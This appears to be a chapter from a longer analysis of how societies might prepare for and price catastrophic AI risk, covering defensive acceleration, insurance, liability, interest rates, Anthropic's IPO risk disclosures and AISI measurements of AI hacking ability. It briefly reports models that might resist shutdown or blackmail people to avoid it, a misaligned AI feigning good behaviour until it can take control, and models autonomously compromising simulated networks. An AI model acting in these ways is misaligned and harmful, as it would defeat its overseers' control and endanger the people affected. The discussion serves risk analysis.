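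The buffer exists because the best AI system of the day keeps getting more expensive to build, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls. Misuse depends on this falling cost, because a system that can help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage is just as dangerous after better systems have overtaken it. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, and they would still fail.

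If costs kept falling at the rate Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, a capability that cost $100 million to build at first would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. A well-funded criminal group could afford it long before a lone attacker could. If a developer published the model or a thief stole it, the delay before attackers got the capability would end at once.

During the buffer, at most a few companies have the capability, and everyone else can learn what is coming. This is like the early notice copper users get from a rising price, except that nobody is automatically paid to act on it. Toner suggests that governments use the time to help utilities rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

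Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, which postpones its end. Better forecasts bring its beginning forward, because people can start preparing for a capability they see coming. She thought in 2025 that the world had already entered the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help of that kind.

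Toner acknowledges that this may fail if several new threats arrive together, or if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already available to the public much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument because, she writes, people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

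### Speeding up the defences

A society can also use the time better if it has more defences ready to deploy. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technology selectively, favouring inventions that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this d/acc, or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential.

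Buterin accepts much of the optimists' history. He wrote that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. But he thinks people had to work towards those fixes deliberately. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and engineers made solar panels cheap after decades of research motivated partly by climate change. He does not expect companies seeking profit to arrive at the right inventions automatically.

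He also thinks AI differs in kind from the telephone or the aeroplane, because it is a new type of mind that may overtake human intelligence. A better comparison is with humans surpassing the other apes. He expects some islands of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and rebuild, but a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors. In his historical examples, repairs came years after the damage began, which is a good reason to want defences against AI in place before any damage starts.

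He sorts defences into four groups. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, and biological defence includes clean indoor air and faster vaccines. He separates cyber defence, where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, from what he calls info defence, where they often can't, as with misleading news.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a 2042 pandemic that might have been five times worse than Covid-19 but dies out within two months. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers detect the virus in a breath. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Such partial measures can be enough because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect three people and clean air halves that, each infects 1.5. If 60%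 of people then take precautions that cut their own transmission by 60%, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96.

Defences such as clean air don't require anyone to spy on laboratories or decide who can be trusted. This matters to Buterin, who fears that a central authority powerful enough to prevent every attack would itself become a danger. Bostrom thought a general defence against cheap weapons would require worldwide surveillance, and d/acc is partly an attempt to avoid choosing between that surveillance and exposure to the weapons. It works best where a cheap, passive defence exists, as it does for airborne disease, but nobody has found such a defence for every threat.

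*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the idea to the scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin argues that if medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, it would be implausible for people in mid-2030 to lack a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as soon as an infection starts. He notes that this argument doesn't cover some other weapons, such as mosquito-sized killer drones.

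A reader in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that he would struggle to explain how the defensive tools got built. The objection is strong because the misaligned AI does most of the inventing in the original scenario, and fast progress protects people only if someone they can trust controls enough of it. Buterin has since criticised a developer's autonomous AI agent for a related reason. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI.

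### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also recommend resilience but reject the idea that AI is like a new species. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and treat it as a tool that people can keep under control. They expect its transformative effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

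*AI as Normal Technology* argues that an invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. A hospital that wants to use AI likewise has to buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. In a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan sums up the state of preparation for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

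Slow adoption gives people time to deal with lost jobs and with accidents in hospitals, but it does little to slow an attacker. The journalist Derek Thompson made a broader objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He agreed that AI is normal in its effect on jobs but thought its dangers abnormal, because AI systems develop abilities that even their makers do not foresee.

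Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agree that an attacker can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. But they say their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what people do to prepare, and never depended on slow adoption.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software security. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs and watching for crashes, on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the wider history was rougher, with teenagers knocking major shopping sites and search engines offline in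 the internet's early years. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

For biological attacks, they want governments to concentrate on the steps that come after an attacker has good instructions. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not AI wrote the instructions. This holds as long as AI does not also replace the practical skill.

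None of this does much about loss of control, which their 2025 essay treated as a far more speculative danger than misuse. The delays they describe slow a new system's spread from its developer to customers, so a developer that uses the system for its own research faces few of them.

### Whether development must slow down as well

The criticism that Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his defences would be fine if powerful AI were half a century away, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, speeding up the good technology would not be enough.

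Buterin answered that if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies approved them each week. The approvals would cover all such chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own military. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. But he regards the pause as temporary, because what needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

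Bernardi and his co-authors make a milder request, that companies release new systems in stages so that others have time to adapt. Toner also supports such delays, and opposes only the attempt to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Kapoor and Narayanan are the most sceptical of restrictions. They think publicly available models lag the best ones by a few months at most, far less than the couple of years that Toner often saw. Longer delays would need ever stricter controls, perhaps including a licence for each model, and a single discovery that made training cheap could make those controls ineffective. They point out that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and online banking now depends on encryption. But they accept that testing before release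 could give defenders useful time, and that limiting access might help in the short run.

So all of them accept short delays, but they disagree over a pause, mostly because some take loss of control more seriously than others. A pause of one or two years is a large sacrifice to prevent hacking, but a small one if the alternative might be extinction. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a mere tool, yet suggests their policies may be right for a different reason. It argues that if AI is that powerful, slowing one's own defences while adversaries improve their weapons would be especially dangerous.

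### Who pays for defences that nobody buys

Companies already sell some defences, such as security software, because the buyer gets most of the benefit. But a stockpile of vaccine against a disease that does not yet exist is a public good, which protects even people who did not help pay for it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that markets undersupply safety for this reason, and that Buterin had not explained what changes to the market would fix this.

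Buterin has since suggested two ways to encourage and fund defences. One is liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay for the misuse of its machines would have a reason to secure them. The other is a better way of funding public goods, and he has worked on several funding methods.

In quadratic funding, many people make small donations and a central pool tops them up. A project receives

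total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … )²

where each *c* is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets only that $100. (Pools are limited, so organisers usually scale the top-ups down.) The formula rewards projects that many people value, but Buterin reports that it often turns into a popularity contest. Projects with eager users campaign for votes, while the obscure software they all depend on gets nothing.

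His latest scheme, deep funding, gives jurors easier questions, because people are bad at judging large quantities. In one well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors therefore compare only two projects at a time, AI models estimate the other comparisons, and the models that agree best with the jurors are given the most weight. This may well divide money more sensibly than a committee would, but someone still has to provide the money.

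The economist Eli Dourado is more hopeful about voluntary funding. In *The political economy of d/acc* (2024), he says that economic history is full of privately provided public goods. The Rockefeller Foundation's wheat programme is one. But governments took over much of the cost of crop breeding once the field had grown, and defences against AI may need to grow faster than crop breeding did.

Bernardi and his co-authors call on governments, philanthropists and companies. Kapoor and Narayanan look mainly to government, and they acknowledge the difficulty. Resilience requires legislators to vote for money and many agencies to cooperate over years, which the American federal government does badly, whereas a president acting alone can quickly restrict a few AI companies. They conclude that the country has to get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but their plan then depends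 on an improvement that nobody has achieved in decades, and the buffer may last only months.

### Measuring how ready a society is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts prepared for governments, found that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Without a way to measure resilience, a government cannot tell whether its spending has achieved anything.

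*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity separately for each type of threat. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services in a cyberattack, or poor health and dense living conditions in a biological attack. Coping capacity is what the country can do right after an attack with its security specialists, emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

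Gandhi and his co-authors tried this on Australia, using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the screening of biological orders and the government's computer security. They did not attempt an overall score, because they meant the exercise to show the practical difficulties, such as finding up-to-date figures. They also could not tell whether Australia was prepared enough, because there is no agreed standard and many of their sources only rank countries against one another.

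Rankings of this kind have misled people before. For biological threats, Gandhi and colleagues drew on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 rated the United States and the United Kingdom the two best-prepared countries in the world. When Covid-19 arrived a few months later, both were late to use their laboratories and plans, and their early death rates were among the highest of any rich country.

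## Whether anyone pays for the risk of an AI catastrophe in advance

Rising copper prices gave miners and inventors a financial reason to act before copper ran out. A price for AI risk could appear in interest rates, insurance premiums, court damages or AI companies' share prices. To work as copper's price did, that price would have to rise with the risk and reward someone for reducing the risk.

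### Interest rates

People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to become very rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that AI could bring about either outcome. If investors took it seriously, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract what savings remained. In symbols,

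*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the extra return people want simply for waiting. δ is the yearly chance of human extinction, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year. With no chance of extinction, the real interest rate is 1 + 0 + 2, or 3%. If investors come to expect a 2% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 5%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years would then sell for about $23 instead of $41, a fall of 44%, which is close to the 45% chance of extinction within those 30 years.

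Economic growth of 30% a year, which some economists think AI could produce, would raise the real interest rate to 31%. Actual rates have been far lower. In the blog post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and that Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4% in 2021. They concluded that investors either did not expect AI to transform the world within 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong. By late 2025 the American 30-year rate had risen to around 2.5%, but government borrowing and central banks also affect it, and it was still below the 3% in the example without extinction risk.

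Low interest rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect a large and imminent danger, but poor evidence about a smaller one. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose users in February 2025 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something close to it by 2100 at about 8%. Most people would find that alarming, but spread evenly over 75 years it comes to about 0.11% a year, which would raise the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. A rise that small would be hard to detect, since the American 30-year rate moved by more than one and a half points in 2022 alone.

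The formula also can't separate expected growth from the risk of extinction. An interest rate of 5% could reflect a 2% chance of extinction with growth at 2%, or no chance of extinction with growth at 4%.

### Whether savers behave as the formula assumes

Someone who fears extinction might still save, because money is useful only in futures where people survive. Evidence about individuals mostly favours Chow and colleagues. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected the world to continue after their deaths. Chow and colleagues looked for research on how interest rates respond to extinction risk and found essentially none.

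The prospect of a catastrophe that leaves survivors probably has the opposite effect and lowers interest rates, because people save for the terrible years they expect to live through. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, the two effects could cancel out and rates might hardly move.

Growth does not necessarily raise interest rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and his co-authors accept Philip Trammell's version of this objection. If growth brings new things to buy, extra money may stay valuable to people no matter how rich they become, and they will keep saving.

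Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates also depends on what one assumes about how its gains are divided. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Most of the gains could go to people who own shares, while everyone else, expecting less, buys safe bonds. An earlier Maresca paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), finds that interest rates rise because households compete for wealth, which will determine how much AI labour each controls. The competition doesn't change anyone's share.

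*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compared US government bond yields before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading developers released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts the opposite, that news of faster progress should raise yields. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

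With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower investors' expectations of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs money) by 0.098 points. Neither change is an obvious reaction to a better AI model. If the second explanation held for all 30 releases and the effects lasted, the reductions would add up to nearly 3 points, so investors' initial estimate of the yearly chance would have had to be at least that high.

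Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation, and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving the public finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Björkegren built on an earlier version of their paper and found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors seem to respond to news about AI, but nobody can tell from their response how likely they think a catastrophe is.

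Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe raised interest rates, higher rates would not pay anyone to make AI safer, and they would make slow work on safety harder to fund. A defence that costs $1 billion now and takes 20 years to pay off must be worth $1.8 billion by then at an interest rate of 3%, and $2.7 billion at 5%. An investor who thinks interest rates understate the risk can bet that they will rise, and Chow and colleagues estimated that such bets on US government bonds could easily make $1 trillion if the market was wrong. But the bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues also suggest that philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on safety, though they would do so out of conviction, since the interest rate would not reward them for it.

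### Insurance

An insurance premium is closer to what is needed, because the company that creates the risk pays the premium and can often lower it by taking precautions. Many factory owners, for example, have installed sprinklers to reduce their premiums.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

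Insurers can cope with large losses if they don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim each year. It can expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the companies' failures are unrelated, claims will rarely total more than about $200 million, and the insurer can set its premiums accordingly. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion.

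Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's market in London that pay out when a chatbot or similar tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI products against a safety standard before insuring them. These policies give businesses a reason to choose reliable systems. But they cover errors costing millions of dollars, such as a chatbot promising customers refunds it shouldn't, and a system that avoids those errors could still help somebody make a pathogen.

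Companies may be unable to buy insurance against an AI catastrophe at any premium. Before Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its risks to investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that covering a catastrophic incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." If a company cannot buy insurance against a risk, no insurer inspects its precautions or charges it more for neglecting them.

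### Damages for near misses

The threat of being sued can deter a company even if it has no insurance. After an extinction, there would be no court, no plaintiff and no company to pay. The threat also weakens for much smaller disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and deaths beyond that limit cost its shareholders nothing more. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading, about $1.3 trillion, would cover 130,000 deaths, but most of that value would disappear if the company had caused them.

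Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge for a catastrophe in advance. They would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation for the actual harm, in smaller cases where things could have gone much worse.

A certain kind of failure might usually cause $1 million of harm, but once in every 1,000 cases cause a $1 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. Under ordinary liability rules, the developer would pay about $1 billion in total for 1,000 such failures and nothing for the catastrophe. Weil's rule would add $1 billion to the damages in each case, spreading the $1 trillion across all 1,000. The developer would then face the full cost of the risk, and would have to pay while it still existed and had money.

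American courts would currently find this hard to accept. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 1,000 times the compensation. Weil recognises that his plan may need new legislation. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems.

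The bigger difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure, the probability of a disaster that did not occur, from the conflicting testimony of each side's experts. Developers would also have a new reason to hide near misses. And if pessimists are right that a misaligned system would behave well until it could take control, the most dangerous systems would cause no smaller harms to sue over first. Weil's proposal suits accidents and misuse better, since they do cause such harms.

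Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. American courts normally require plaintiffs to show an injury, which is difficult when no catastrophe has happened.

### How nuclear power handled the same problem

The nuclear industry faced a similar gap in the 1950s. American insurers would insure a reactor for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost, and utilities did not want to risk bankruptcy over the rest. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to cover a further $500 million and removed all liability above that.

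Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. They must now carry $500 million of insurance on each reactor. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage above that limit. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so most of the cost of a worst-case accident is above the limit and remains unpriced.

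That limit is a subsidy, and AI developers would presumably welcome one like it. The shared payments are the more useful precedent. Every owner helps pay for an accident at any plant, so they all have a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer they own considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

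The same arrangement could work for AI because only a few companies build the most capable systems. If each had to help pay for a disaster caused by a rival, a leading developer would have a reason to help the others take precautions, which would counteract some of the pressure to race. But nuclear inspectors could draw on decades of experience with valves, pumps and radiation, and the government could refuse a licence to an owner that didn't take part. Neither exists yet for AI. Even a large pool would also cover only disasters that left its members able to pay.

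### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing by the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to prevent it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

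Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves, since an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue over it later. The filing therefore describes even disasters as threats to the business. For instance, a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and new rules for all of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

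Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares anyway, which *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports was a record. The shares sold for $83 on 18 November and closed the next day at about $97. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that they rose on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

High share prices in AI companies do not show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely, because an investor who counts only money can lose no more than the price of the shares. Suppose a company can take a gamble that has a 1% chance of ending the world and otherwise adds 10% to the company's value. On average, the shares are then worth 0.99 × 1.10, or 1.089 times what they were before, a gain of 8.9%. Selling the shares in protest would not reduce the 1% chance of catastrophe.

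Extinction also can't make one company's shares cheaper than another's. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, and let *a* and *b* be what investors expect two assets to be worth if people survive. Then

price of first ÷ price of second = (1 − *p*)*a* ÷ (1 − *p*)*b* = *a* ÷ *b*

and *p* cancels out. Andrews and Farboodi prove a more general version of this for assets that pay out at the same time. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about Anthropic's shares and bonds, observing that if the company kills everyone, the two will "perform identically". So the market gives a dangerous developer no penalty compared with a safe one, or with a company that makes biscuits.

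Smaller disasters don't cancel out in this way, because lawsuits and new rules would hurt some companies more than others. The serious incidents of mid-2026 might have shown how much investors care about safety, but Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both still private, so neither had a daily share price that could fall. The Paypers describes how potential buyers lowered their valuations of Anthropic in the weeks before it listed. In early October they were willing to consider up to $2 trillion. They came down to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The reported reasons were the company's finances and the state of the market, and safety wasn't mentioned.

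Even if the share price did respond to safety, it would have limited power over the company. Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them, whether they want the company to hurry or to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing new systems, whatever the business or political pressure. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic makes clear in the filing that it will not slow the wider race on its own, and says it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Amodei's promise may be sincere, but it depends on the founders' judgement rather than on any financial reward from the market.

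### What safety would be worth

People would pay a good deal for protection from extinction if somebody could sell it to them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles (Chad) Jones, whose work Pethokoukis cites, starts with what people already pay to avoid smaller risks. If they will pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, economists say they value a life at $10 million. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of annual output.

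That is what complete protection would be worth, but real spending would remove only part of the risk, and Jones's full model allows for this. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, summarises the results in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, May 2026). Some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if one gives no weight to future generations, and the main version justifies more than 8%. For comparison, Jones notes that countries gave up around 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19.

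*The Economics of p(doom)* models the choices of a benevolent planner. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI will be able to do all valuable work and will take over the important decisions, and that people will not be able to reverse this. Under these assumptions, AI makes everyone extremely rich if it is well aligned, but may kill everyone if it is misaligned. The planner pays large sums to reduce the chance of extinction, and often prefers not to build the AI if that chance can't be reduced to zero. The paper leaves out accidents and misuse, so on its own assumptions it understates the danger.

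The result depends heavily on γ. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption raises the value of that year only from 6 to 7, because extra consumption soon adds almost nothing. The planner would then accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. If γ is 1, as in the interest-rate example, the value of a year has no ceiling. Consuming 400 times as much raises it from 6 to about 12, and the planner would accept a risk of nearly 50% for that gain. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.) Growiec and Prettner consider a ceiling more realistic. They find that the planner would pay very large amounts for safety even without one, because a planner willing to accept a risk still benefits from reducing it.

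Actual spending is far lower. Philanthropists gave roughly $100 million for AI safety research in 2024. Governments have added more through their safety institutes, and Britain's began with £100 million. AI companies don't publish comparable totals, but even $10 billion a year from all sources combined would be about 0.03% of American GDP.

### Why the money does not appear

Leigh's lecture gives several reasons for the shortfall. Future generations would lose the most from extinction, but they can't vote, sue or buy insurance. Safety is a public good for countries too, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Companies keep most of the profit from a more capable AI system, but their rivals and the public get much of the benefit from a safeguard. As a result, Leigh says, people are often better at inventing dangerous technologies than the safeguards for them.

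He also points out how little anyone knows about the size of the risk. Insurers know that a house has about a one-in-300 chance of catching fire in a given year because many houses have burned down, but there is no such record for human extinction. Politicians also have reason to wait, because voters are more likely to notice a government's response to a crisis than a crisis it prevented.

Benefits to future generations and other countries only partly explain the low spending on AI safety. Jones's figures count only people alive today, and the United States would gain from safety spending even if it counted only American lives. One per cent of its GDP is about $300 billion. If 340 million Americans each value their lives at $10 million, they should be willing to pay that much in total to cut each person's chance of dying by about one in 11,000. A government that cared only about Americans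 and expected the spending to reduce the risk by that much would already be paying for it.

So the better explanation is that governments do not believe in the risk, do not know what to buy, or see no political reward in buying it. Not knowing what to buy is partly a fair excuse. Nobody has shown that $300 billion a year would reduce the risk by one in 11,000, or by any other amount, and the field could not sensibly spend that much next year. That is a good reason to start with research into which defences work, which would cost far less.

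### What a working price would look like

When the American government taxed CFCs, it could measure what it was taxing. A pound of a given CFC does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, and a company that halved its use also halved its tax. AI risk has no comparable unit. Governments could tax the computing power used for training, which is reasonably easy to measure, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. The tax would discourage large systems but wouldn't reward developers for making them safer.

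A better charge would shrink as a developer improved its precautions, and would be due while the developer could still pay. Compulsory insurance with shared payments, as in the nuclear industry, could meet both conditions if inspectors could tell safer systems from more dangerous ones. The inspectors would have to be independent, because a developer that sets its own risk score will set it low. The charge would also have to apply to rivals in other countries, or careful companies would pay more than careless ones and might lose the race to them.

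Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and their findings would be an obvious basis for charging it in advance for the risk of a catastrophe. For now, an unfavourable finding might embarrass Anthropic or delay a product, but no insurer or government has agreed to charge it more as a result.

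## Whether defences can keep pace with AI

Spending on defence improves safety only if the defence is ready in time. Farmers and oil users had years to respond to scarcity and used nearly all of that time. For AI, the best measurements of speed come from computer security, where researchers have timed both attacks and repairs.

### How long earlier responses took

Borlaug started work in Mexico in 1944, and by 1956 the country grew enough wheat to feed itself. His short-stemmed varieties reached Mexican farmers in 1962 and Indian farmers a few years later, and by 1970 they covered roughly a third of India's wheat land. Getting from the first research to widespread planting in India therefore took about 26 years, most of it spent on breeding. Once Indian farmers could get the seed, it spread that widely within about five years.

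Oil users took longer to switch. After Arab states cut exports in October 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Americans used less oil for two years, but their consumption then rose to a record in 1978. It fell substantially only after a second price shock in 1979, and by 1983 it was 19% below the peak. Part of the delay came from the time it took to replace equipment. Congress set fuel economy standards for cars in 1975, but these first applied to 1978 models, and drivers kept their old cars until they wore out.

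These responses were quick enough because the underlying problems grew slowly. At the late-1960s growth rate of about 2% a year, world population would double in 35 years.

### How fast AI hacking is improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them hacking tasks that take human experts different lengths of time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

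In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, or nearly tripling in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Two models tested in the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so these tests can no longer measure how good the models are. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

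Lyptus Research, an independent group, found a slightly slower trend using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. It put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that results depend heavily on how much computing the model may use. When limited to two million tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded at three-hour tasks half the time. With ten million tokens, it succeeded as often at tasks of ten and a half hours. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over the years, so its figures understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

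Short tasks are only part of a real attack, and AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six out of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three out of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and their designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

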